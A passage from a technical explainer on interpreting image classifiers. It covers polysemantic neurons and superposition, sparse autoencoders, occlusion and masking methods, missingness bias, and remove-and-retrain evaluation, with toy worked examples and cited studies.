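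These channels were a favourable case. The researchers chose them partly because curves are easy to draw and only a few layers separate the channels from the input. They say they understood the basics at first glance, but the full investigation took months instead of the week they had expected. In the next layer, mixed4a, a first impression would have been less reliable. One channel there appears to detect upward-facing curves but also responds at two other angles. When the researchers looked at the photographs that excite it, they found the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

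## Whether a single neuron is the right thing to visualise

The curve detectors were also a favourable case because each channel responds mainly to one kind of pattern. Other neurons may not have one such pattern, though we assume they do when we ask what excites them most. A neuron may respond to a concept that comes in very different forms, such as a shop seen from inside and from the street, or to several unrelated concepts. The network may also represent a concept through a combination of many neurons, none of which represents it alone. Better pictures of a neuron can reveal different forms of a concept or a mixture of concepts, but a concept spread over many neurons may not show up in any one neuron's picture.

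### One concept with several appearances

An output neuron for "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront. If the search for an image that excites the neuron starts from noise, nothing determines which of these appears, and the image may contain fragments of both in different places. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, therefore ran activation maximisation several times for each neuron, starting from a different kind of photograph each time.

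1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and record the 4,096 activations that each produces in the seventh layer of an AlexNet-type network.
2. Compress each list to 50 numbers and then to two, so that similar photographs lie close together on a flat map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Start the search from each of these averages.

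For "grocery store", the results included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the shop seen from the car park. For "bell pepper", they included a single red pepper on a white background and green peppers on the plant. In the first two layers, the images for a single neuron did not vary noticeably. From the third layer upwards they varied more and more, first in rotation and colour, then in higher layers in the number and type of objects.

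The four-pixel network, with S = 2·min(1, a + b) + c, has two such facets, since either a or b alone is enough. A search from (1, 0, 0.9, 0.9) ends at (1, 0, 1, 0.9), and one from (0, 1, 0.8, 1) ends at (0, 1, 1, 1). But with a small penalty on squared pixel values, both searches end at the same mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). A good starting image therefore helps only if the search stays near it, and in the real network it sometimes didn't. When Nguyen and colleagues started from an image of a stuffed pepper, the search produced a whole pepper.

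The method also can't tell us how many facets a neuron has, because the researchers chose the number ten themselves.

### Unrelated concepts in one neuron

One neuron in the sixth layer seemed to combine a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 images that excited it most also included whales and sharks, so perhaps it responds to anything underwater. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether the neuron represents that broader concept or several separate ones, even after projecting its activations back to the pixels with the deconvnet.

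Other neurons respond to things with no plausible common theme, and Olah and colleagues call these neurons **polysemantic**. They describe an InceptionV1 channel that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share.

A neuron that responds to several things is multifaceted if those things belong together and polysemantic if they don't. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and later neurons combine the two. Olah and colleagues count these neurons as multifaceted because both pathways detect dog heads. But a neuron could combine cats and cars with the same arithmetic. We use our own concepts to judge which combinations make sense, so the weights alone may not be enough to classify a borderline case like the underwater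 neuron.

Polysemantic neurons also make it harder to trace how a network works. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

### One concept spread over many neurons

InceptionV1 also has a channel that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several channels that mainly detect dogs, rather than passing it to another car channel.

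Visualising something like this requires a **direction**, a list of weights with one for each channel in a layer. Its activation is the weighted sum of the channels' activations. A single channel is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

Researchers have disagreed about whether single neurons deserve special attention. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single neurons in high layers with random directions in the space of activations and found no difference under several methods of analysis. They suggested that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. But *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do.

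There is a reason to expect some alignment between features and neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Without the ReLU, one could mix a layer's neurons, undo the mixing in the next layer's weights, and leave the network's output unchanged. With the ReLU, this no longer works, so the neurons' own directions are special. This encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

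### Three features in two neurons

The main explanation for the lack of alignment is **superposition**, which means that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as few of those features are present at once. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a colour or the presence of a car, that the layer represents by a direction.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with three colours and two neurons. Each colour has a direction, and the three directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

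red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

For an image with amounts r, g and b of the colours, the first neuron's value before any ReLU is r − 0.5g − 0.5b and the second's is 0.87(g − b). Suppose each image in a collection contains only one colour, at full strength. The last two columns show what happens if we turn the triangle by 45 degrees.

| Colour in the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, turned | Neuron 2, turned |
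|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.26 | −0.97 |

In the original arrangement, the top images are red for neuron 1 and green for neuron 2. Someone looking only at top images would never learn that the layer represents blue. Rotating the triangle leaves the colours just as distinct, but the top images for both neurons are now red. Neuron 1 also responds weakly to blue and neuron 2 to green, so both look polysemantic.

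A later layer can still recover the colours. It multiplies the two activations by each colour's direction, adds up the products and applies a ReLU. For pure red in the original arrangement, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU leaves (1, 0, 0). If red and green are both present at full strength, the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the right colours at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel and the result is zero.

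Sparsity matters because without it, different inputs can produce the same activations. A dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), and a pinkish salmon, (1, 2/3, 2/3), both give the activations (1/3, 0), so no later layer can distinguish them. If no image contains more than two of the colours, each pair of activations can come from only one combination of colours.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how far this extends to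 real networks.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons. Superposition may cause some polysemantic neurons, but a layer with more than enough neurons for its features could also have them if those features didn't line up with individual neurons. The same paper questions the assumption that a single direction represents each feature.

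### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions, we need a way to find those directions. A **sparse autoencoder** tries to do this without anyone naming the features in advance. Its input is x, the list of a layer's activations at one position in the image.

1. **The encoder** turns x into a longer list, z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc). Each entry of z is the activation of one candidate feature.
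2. **A sparsity rule** keeps most of z at or near zero. It can be a penalty on the size of the entries, or a rule that keeps only the largest few.
3. **The decoder** rebuilds the original activations as x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the original layer, and the columns together form the **dictionary**.
4. **Training** adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|, while the network under study stays fixed.

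In the colour example, the dictionary would ideally contain the directions for red, green and blue. The activations (1/3, 0) could mean dark red or salmon, and both descriptions rebuild them perfectly. But the entries for dark red add up to 1/3 and those for salmon to 7/3, so the penalty favours dark red. The autoencoder's answers depend on the assumption that features are sparse, and this one is wrong if the image was salmon.

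Each entry of z is a number computed from the image, so it can replace f(x) in any of the visualisation questions. One can collect the photographs that activate a feature most, or synthesise an image for it. *SALVE* synthesised an image for one feature of a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes, and the image showed objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. On a photograph of a golf ball, weaker features marked the surface texture and parts of the club.

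### The missing curve detectors

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers of InceptionV1, the network in which earlier researchers had found the curve detectors. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many features as the layers had channels. Gorton trained the autoencoders on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled those with strong activations more often.

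In mixed3b, the layer with the curve detectors, Gorton trained only on one branch, a group of channels with 5 by 5 filters. Earlier work had found that the curve detectors were concentrated there. To interpret a feature, Gorton synthesised images for it and looked at photographs whose activations fell in each of ten equal intervals between zero and the feature's highest activation.

Gorton then repeated the earlier test with drawn curves of varying angle and radius. Some of the features closely matched the known channels. Others filled gaps in the family by responding to curves at angles that no single channel covered. Like blue in the two-neuron example, these curves were represented in the layer without a neuron of their own. The drawings are more convincing evidence of this than a set of top images would be, because they show the response at each angle tested.

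The autoencoder also split up some puzzling channels. One channel responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the features researchers find depend on the penalty they choose.

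Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't try to show systematically that they are typical. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on the whole of mixed3b, even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch. Many features seem to be spread across branches, so the original autoencoders, trained on a single branch, would have missed some of them. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports features in superposition across layers.

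### Are the features easier to interpret?

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tried to measure how interpretable such features are in three vision transformers. A captioning program describes each square of a 4 by 4 grid laid over an image. A language model takes the captions and activations for each square of five images that strongly activate a feature, and generates a guess at what the feature detects. It then uses that guess to predict the activations in ten other images, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

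The autoencoders reconstructed the transformers' activations well, accounting for 89 to 99% of the variance. But the average scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43 across three kinds of autoencoder and three collections of photographs. The plain kind was hardly sparse, with about half its features active at once. A kind with under 1% active did better on the whole, with scores from 0.28 to 0.43.

A score may also be low because the captions discard visual detail. In a survey of 16 people covering two features, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62 across 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The score therefore probably tracks human judgement to some degree, but we can't say how closely. The main comparison also omits the transformers' original neurons, so it doesn't show whether the features improve on them.

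Chiaburu and colleagues also found that common measures of autoencoder quality disagree. In theory, sparse features should go with a dictionary of clearly different directions, but the sparser autoencoders in their results had more similar directions. They compared only three kinds of autoencoder, so this could be a peculiarity of those designs. But a separate measure of whether a feature stands for one thing did not correlate strongly with their score either.

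Even a high score might not mean much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on language models but kept each dictionary direction near its random starting point. A language model used a description of each feature to predict which texts would activate that feature. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 90% for ordinary autoencoders.

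The directions in this baseline were not entirely random. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which let them turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but a turn of that size can raise a direction's similarity with an initially unrelated feature to 0.6. When the researchers froze the encoder completely, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Training therefore seems to matter, though the standard score can fail to reveal a large restriction on it.

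Their test with artificial data is more worrying. They generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth kind recovered 43%. An autoencoder trained on photographs could likewise reconstruct a layer well and still miss most of its rare features.

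A network's features may look meaningful even if its weights are untrained. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for autoencoders trained on language models with random weights and those trained on language models with learned weights. The same problem probably affects image networks, though the scores may differ. Photographs of grass resemble each other whether or not a network has learned anything about grass, so the images that most excite a feature can look coherent just because the dataset contains similar images.

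### Whether a feature affects the output

A feature can also be real and easy to name but have little effect on the prediction. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a convolutional network to recognise 70 families of aircraft, then trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's last convolutional stage. Sharma picked eight features with recognisable themes, such as cockpits, landing gear and biplane struts, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most.

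Blurring the patch and its immediate surroundings changed the predicted family in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random region. But setting the feature to zero at every position never changed the prediction. On average, zeroing the feature lowered the score of the correct class by 0.098, whereas the blur lowered it by 4.5.

Sharma had therefore used the features to find parts of the image that matter, but the network did not depend on any single feature. Blurring a region removes everything in it, including what other features respond to. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread across several features, in which case one would have to remove them together to see their effect.

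*SALVE* got a much larger effect by suppressing a feature for churches, which reduced the network's accuracy on churches to nearly zero. However, its method weakens the classifier's weights on every channel that the feature's direction involves, so it also weakens other features that use those channels. *SALVE* also shows why top images are not enough. Photographs of churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps strongly activated a "tower" feature. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, perhaps because the network can also recognise a church by its stained glass or steeple.

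Another way to test a feature is to activate it directly. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) did this in systems where a vision encoder passes its output to a language model. They gave the encoder a blank white image, added a multiple of one feature's direction to its activations at every position, and prompted the language model to describe the image. Since the image is empty, the description should come from the added direction, though the prompt and the language model's biases also have some influence. Random directions produced much worse descriptions.

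The blank-image method avoids a problem that dataset searches have had from the start, which is that an explanation can name the bird when the feature responds to the branch. For one feature, an explanation based on top images mentioned a bird perched among blossoms, while the blank-image method gave a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. In one of the two systems, explanations from top images with a heatmap described an animal instead of the background for 125 of these features. Hiding the inactive parts of the images reduced this to 23, and the blank-image method produced no such errors.

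But the blank-image descriptions were less accurate overall. The researchers had an image generator draw each description and checked whether the generated image activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For the same system, it did so about 68% of the time with the blank-image method and 72 to 79% with top images. Adding the feature's direction while showing the top images raised this to between 79 and 84%. With heatmaps, however, the combined method still wrongly described backgrounds as animals in 116 of the 300 cases.

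A blank image with one strong feature added may also produce activations that no photograph would. Geirhos and colleagues raised the same worry about synthesised images. The method tests how the feature affects the language model's description, and that effect may not match what normally activates the feature.

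## What happens when part of the image is covered

**Occlusion** means covering part of an image and seeing how the network's output changes. Sharma did this by blurring small patches of aircraft photographs. Occlusion is one of the simplest ways to explain a single prediction, because it only requires running the network and reading its output. If covering a dog's face lowers the score for "dog", the network was presumably using the face. But the result also depends on what else is in the photograph, how large the covered region is and what replaces it.

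### How to make an occlusion map

1. Run the network on the photograph and record the output, f(x).
2. Replace a square of pixels with a fill value, such as grey.
3. Run the network again and subtract the new output from the original one.
4. Move the square a few pixels and repeat until it has passed over the whole image.

If the squares overlap, each pixel lies under several of them, and the usual solution is to average their results:

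M(p) = average of [f(x) − f(x with square t set to v)] over all squares t that cover pixel p

*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) applies the same rule to electrical signals by sliding a one-cycle window along a voltage recording.

The number of network runs depends on the step size. A 50-pixel square that moves 10 pixels at a time has 18 positions across a 224-pixel image and 18 down, so the map takes 18 × 18 = 324 runs, plus one for the uncovered photograph. Steps of 5 pixels raise the 324 to 1,225. With 10-pixel steps, 25 squares cover a pixel near the middle but only one covers the top left pixel, so the map is less reliable near the edges.

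One can record the activation of a channel inside the network, the probability of the correct class, or just the top label, and these can respond differently to the same square. A class's probability can fall just because the square raises another class's score. In the earlier example of two classes scoring 2.5 and 1, a grey square that looks like the second class might raise that class's score to 2. The first class's probability would then drop from 0.82 to 0.62, although its own score is still 2.5. The top label changes only if another class overtakes the first, so a map of labels doesn't show where the square almost changed it.

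### Three photographs and five dogs

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network located the object in a photograph or identified it from the surroundings. In their grey-square experiment, they recorded all three outputs for three photographs, using the strongest layer 5 channel for each photograph.

The first photograph showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The strongest channel responded to the dog's face, and covering the face lowered both the channel's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". The top label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the face and not the ball.

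In the second image, whose correct class was "car wheel", the strongest channel responded to lettering on the car, but covering the wheel reduced the probability of the correct class the most. The third image contained several subjects, and its correct class was "Afghan hound". The strongest channel responded to faces, but the probability of the correct class fell when the square covered the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain the difference by noting that the classifier uses many channels.

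In two of the three photographs, the most active channel was a poor guide to what mattered for the prediction. Someone who looked only at that channel would have thought the network recognised the car wheel by its lettering. The probability maps are good evidence that the network was not relying on background alone in these photographs, but three examples are too few to establish how often that is true.

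In the five-dog experiment, covering an eye or the nose changed layer 5 more consistently from dog to dog than covering random places did. The random places are a useful control because a grey patch could cause similar changes wherever it is placed. But all five dogs faced the camera, so their eyes may have been in similar positions in the photographs. Layer 5 still encodes position, so unless the random patches also matched in position, some of the consistency could come from covering the same part of the image each time.

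### What a drop in the score can mean

The four-pixel network shows how easily an occlusion map can mislead. Its score is S = 2·min(1, a + b) + c, and the image (1, 1, 0.5, 0) scores 2.5. The table gives the drop in score for three fill values.

| Covered pixels | Black (0) | Grey (0.5) | White (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
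| all four | 2.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Covering one pixel at a time with black gives the map (0, 0, 0.5, 0). Only c shows up, although a and b together supply 2.0 of the 2.5 points, because either a or b is enough to keep those 2.0 points when the other is covered. With grey, the map is all zeros. Even covering the entire image with grey doesn't change the score, because a uniformly grey image also scores 2.5.

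A region can matter even if covering it has no effect on the score. In a real network, covering a region that doesn't matter can also lower the score, because a strange-looking patch can do that by itself.

The size of the covered region matters too. Suppose the pixels lie in a row and we slide a black window two pixels wide along it. Covering a and b lowers the score by 2.0, while covering either b and c or c and d lowers it by 0.5. If we give each pixel the average drop over the windows that cover it, we get (2.0, 1.25, 0.5, 0.5). The map now shows that a and b matter, but it gives them different values although they play identical roles, and it gives d the same value as c although d has no effect on the score. A larger window is more likely to cover all the copies of some evidence, but it also attributes some of their effect to neighbouring pixels.

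### Covering random combinations of regions

If two regions can stand in for each other, one has to cover them together, and a single square can't do that when they are far apart. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many random combinations instead. Their method gives each pixel the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

importance(p) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M(p) = 1]

Here M is a random mask with 1 for each visible pixel and 0 for each blacked-out pixel, and ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel.

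For the four-pixel image, suppose each pixel stays visible with probability 1/2. The average score over the masks that leave a visible is 2.25, because the first part of the score is always 2 and c adds 0.25 on average. The value is also 2.25 for b, 2.0 for c and 1.75 for d. The average over all masks is 1.75, so an irrelevant pixel gets 1.75 rather than zero, and only the differences between pixels are meaningful. Subtracting 1.75 gives the map (0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0), which puts the pixels in a sensible order. Pixel a gets a positive value because b is also hidden in half of the masks that hide a.

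Choosing whether to cover each pixel of a photograph independently would produce fine speckle, which can make a network's output erratic, and would require far more masks. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random offset. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, the latter about 25 times as many runs as the 324-run map needed.

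One of their examples was a photograph of sheep in which ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The map for "cow" marked the one black sheep, perhaps because the training photographs contained few black sheep.

"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" compares methods by removing pixels, most important first, and measuring the area under the curve of the class probability. A lower area is better because it means the probability fell sooner. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 and a 64-pixel sliding square scored 0.142. In the reverse test, which restores pixels to a blurred image, a higher area is better, and RISE scored 0.727 and the sliding square 0.662.

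This is weaker evidence than it looks, because RISE and the deletion test both cover pixels with black. Petsiuk and colleagues say that in the deletion test "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", and a strange patch can fool it just as a loss of visual evidence can. They also acknowledge that RISE takes a lot of computation and sometimes gives noisy maps, especially when a photograph contains objects of different sizes.

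**Shapley values**, which come from cooperative game theory, also average over combinations of regions. The calculation starts with a fully covered image and uncovers the regions one at a time in a random order. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that region is uncovered, over all possible orders. In the four-pixel example with black fill, a adds 2 in the half of the orders where it appears before b and nothing in the other half, so its value is 1. The four values are (1, 1, 0.5, 0), and they add up to 2.5, the image's score minus the score of a fully black image.

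The Shapley values don't show that a and b are interchangeable. A network that computes a + b + c would give the image the same score, 2.5, and the same Shapley values, but blacking out a alone would lower that score by a full point. With a grey fill, all the values for the original network are zero, so averaging over combinations does not solve the problem of choosing a fill.

Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for most images. Dividing an image into 16 regions gives 65,536 combinations to run, and dividing it into 196 patches gives about 10⁵⁹. The popular method SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

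### Searching for the smallest mask that matters

Instead of averaging over random masks, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a small region whose removal lowers the class probability as much as possible:

m* = argmin λ·Σ(1 − m) + f_c(x with mask m)

The mask m is 1 where the image stays intact and 0 where the fill replaces it completely. The first term penalises removing too much of the image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper also defines the opposite search, which looks for the smallest region that keeps the probability high.

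The two searches can give different answers. In the four-pixel example with black fill, using the score for f_c and λ = 0.6, the best mask for lowering the score removes both a and b, while the best mask for keeping it high keeps only one of them. If a and b are a dog's ears, both must be covered before the network stops recognising the dog, but one visible ear is enough for it to recognise the dog.

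The search follows the gradient with respect to the mask. If it starts from the untouched image (1, 1, 0.5, 0), dimming a or b slightly doesn't change the score, so the penalty keeps both of them and the search never finds the better mask. Fong and Vedaldi instead start with a circular mask in the centre of the photograph, just large enough to remove nearly all of the class probability, and the search then restores whatever it can.

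The search can also find a pattern that disrupts the network rather than a region that contains evidence. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. Another, meant to remove a pole, added sharp marks to the sky. To discourage this, Fong and Vedaldi use a coarse 28 by 28 mask, penalise differences between neighbouring values and shift the mask by a few pixels at random during the search. They also usually blur the region rather than fill it with a constant colour or noise, since blurring adds fewer sharp edges.

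The resulting masks can correct a mistaken explanation. For a photograph of a truck, another method had marked the rear bumper, but blurring a box there raised the class probability from 0.717 to 0.850. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Covering each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Fong and Vedaldi suspect that ImageNet's chocolate sauce photographs contain more spoons than jars.

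They checked whether the masks depended on the blur by simplifying them and applying them to 5,000 photographs with all three fills. The probability fell quickly with each fill. But in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) later learned masks for ResNet-50 using black fill. They found that removing the patches these masks marked changed the prediction no faster than removing random patches. A drop in probability therefore needs to be compared with the drop from a random mask of the same area.

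Fong and Vedaldi's masks did better than ordinary occlusion maps on one test and worse on another. When they used the maps to draw a box around the main object, the error rate was 43.1 to 44.0% for the masks and 48.6 to 51.2% for occlusion. When they checked whether the strongest point in the map lay on the object, the masks were right 37.5% of the time and occlusion 44.5%. Neither test measures what the network used. If the label referred to the sauce, both would count a map that marked the spoon as wrong, even if the network had relied on the spoon.

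### What to put in the hole

A convolutional network requires a number for every pixel, so covering part of an image means replacing its pixels with other values. The network may react to these new values, and Jain and colleagues call the resulting distortion **missingness bias**.

When random 16-by-16-pixel patches covering half of each ImageNet photograph were blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Scattered black squares look somewhat like a crossword. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were removed.

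Removing patches often changed the label, even when the least important-looking ones were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was covered, the new label usually had little to do with the original one. In such cases the drop in the correct label's score is due more to the black squares than to the loss of what was under them.

The bias is probably less serious for a traditional occlusion map. A single 50-pixel square covers 5% of the image, and Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large patches. Methods that cover many regions at once are more susceptible. RISE hides about half of the image in each run, which addresses the problem of interchangeable regions but may make the bias worse. Its large cells and soft edges might reduce the bias, but its tests with black fill don't measure by how much.

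Jain and colleagues measured how the fill colour affects LIME, another method that covers random sets of regions. LIME fits a weighted sum to the resulting class scores and uses each region's weight as its importance. They ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the most important regions for each pair of colours. On ResNet-50, the explanations agreed only slightly more than random ones would.

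Choosing a different colour doesn't solve the problem. The average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave results much like those for black.

Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it. It also leaves some of the evidence in place. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the subject of a completely blurred photograph, and Petsiuk and colleagues point out that when a small region is blurred, a good classifier can often fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. So if blurring a region has no effect, the network may still be using the region's colours or broad shapes, just as the four-pixel score survives when we replace two white pixels with grey.

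A generative network can also fill the covered area with plausible content. *GANMEX* (2020) generates fills that depend on which other class is being compared, and reports that occlusion with these fills did best overall in a test that trained new classifiers on images without the marked pixels. But if one of a dog's ears is covered and the other is visible, the generator is likely to put the covered ear back. The drop then measures only the evidence that can't be inferred from the rest of the photograph. That can be useful, but it differs from the drop when the ear is missing.

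The later layers of a vision transformer can work with any number of patches, so researchers can delete the covered patches instead of filling them. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small transformer mostly kept its original prediction or changed to a related class. Part of the advantage over ResNet-50 comes from the choice of network, because the transformer was already much less biased than ResNet-50 when the patches were blacked out. Deleting the patches reduced the bias further.

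One can also include covered images in a convolutional network's training data, so that they are no longer unusual inputs. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half of the patches missing, its predictions became much more stable, and its LIME explanations did better than random ones in a removal test, which they had not done before. But retraining produces a different network, and an explanation of its predictions may not apply to the original, such as a classifier that a hospital already uses.

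### Removing pixels and training again

Researchers also cover pixels to judge other explanations. If a map marks the important pixels, removing them should lower the network's accuracy. But removing any pixels creates strange images, so accuracy may fall even if the map is wrong.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed **ROAR** ("remove and retrain"), which works as follows.

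1. Make an importance map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the most important pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Compare the result with that for pixels chosen at random.

ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to name the object, and most of the original drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with them.

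In this test, removing the pixels marked by three common gradient-based maps reduced a retrained network's accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Without retraining, the same maps had appeared to work. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For three methods, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed.

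But ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the altered images, not what the original network used. In the earlier collection of four-pixel images, d is bright whenever c is. If we black out c in every image and train a new network, it can learn to use d instead and lose little accuracy. We might then conclude that c was unimportant, although the original network used c and ignored d.

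An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues raises the same problem. They generated data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the answer:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label is whether z is positive. The vector a is zero except in four places, so only four of the 16 inputs carry information about z. η is noise that affects all the inputs, and ε is a little more noise. When the 12 uninformative inputs were removed first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until informative inputs were removed too. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, since it exposes a ranking that puts the useless inputs first. However, a linear model can use those 12 inputs to estimate η and subtract it from the others. If the original model did so, it relied on them, and the test without retraining correctly showed that.

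Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different model from the one that produced the map, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is gone. They suggest removing pixels in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) identifies another weakness: the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, if a map marks a bird precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a hole that still shows the network the bird's shape.

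The shape of the removed area also has a large effect. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared removing random single pixels from photographs of birds with removing one random rectangle of the same total area. With half of each image removed, retrained networks were right 71% of the time for scattered pixels and 28% for a rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. Neither method uses any information about the network. Scattered pixels have neighbours that look much like them, whereas a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

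This suggests that simply blurring a map, so that it marks larger, more connected areas, could improve its ROAR score. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet when Song and colleagues tested blurring on three datasets, with nine kinds of map and three amounts of removal, it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons using ROAD, a later variant of the test.

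The methods that did best in the original ROAR study tended to remove whole objects, which may partly explain their success. A fairer test would compare each map with random regions similar in shape as well as area.

### Fill values in medical images

A black or grey patch covering part of a medical scan can look like a finding, because healthy tissue or the background may normally be black or grey too. In a photograph, a black square usually just looks odd.

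Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a transformer trained to detect brain tumours. It correctly labelled a scan "tumour", but its prediction changed to "healthy" when they blacked out parts of the scan outside the tumour. Across many scans, covering patches shifted the predictions towards "healthy" even when they avoided the central patches most likely to contain the tumour. An occlusion map of such a classifier could therefore mark harmless tissue as evidence of disease.

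They measure the bias by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare how often the classifier predicts each class on covered and uncovered scans. If it labels half of the uncovered scans healthy and 80% of the covered ones, the divergence is about 0.19. Their method, **MCal**, reduces the bias by correcting the classifier's output without changing the classifier. It turns the class scores z into Wz + b, where W and b are fitted so that the corrected prediction for a covered scan matches the original prediction for the whole scan. With two classes, only six numbers have to be fitted.

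MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the classifier did, although retraining did better on the brain scans. Since such a small correction can remove much of the shift, Sridhar and colleagues argue that the bias is often superficial. But an even balance of predictions does not guarantee a better map. The constant b changes the scores of all covered scans equally, so only W can change which region causes the largest drop in a score. MCal also learns to predict "tumour" for scans in which the covering has hidden the tumour, where "healthy" might be a reasonable answer.

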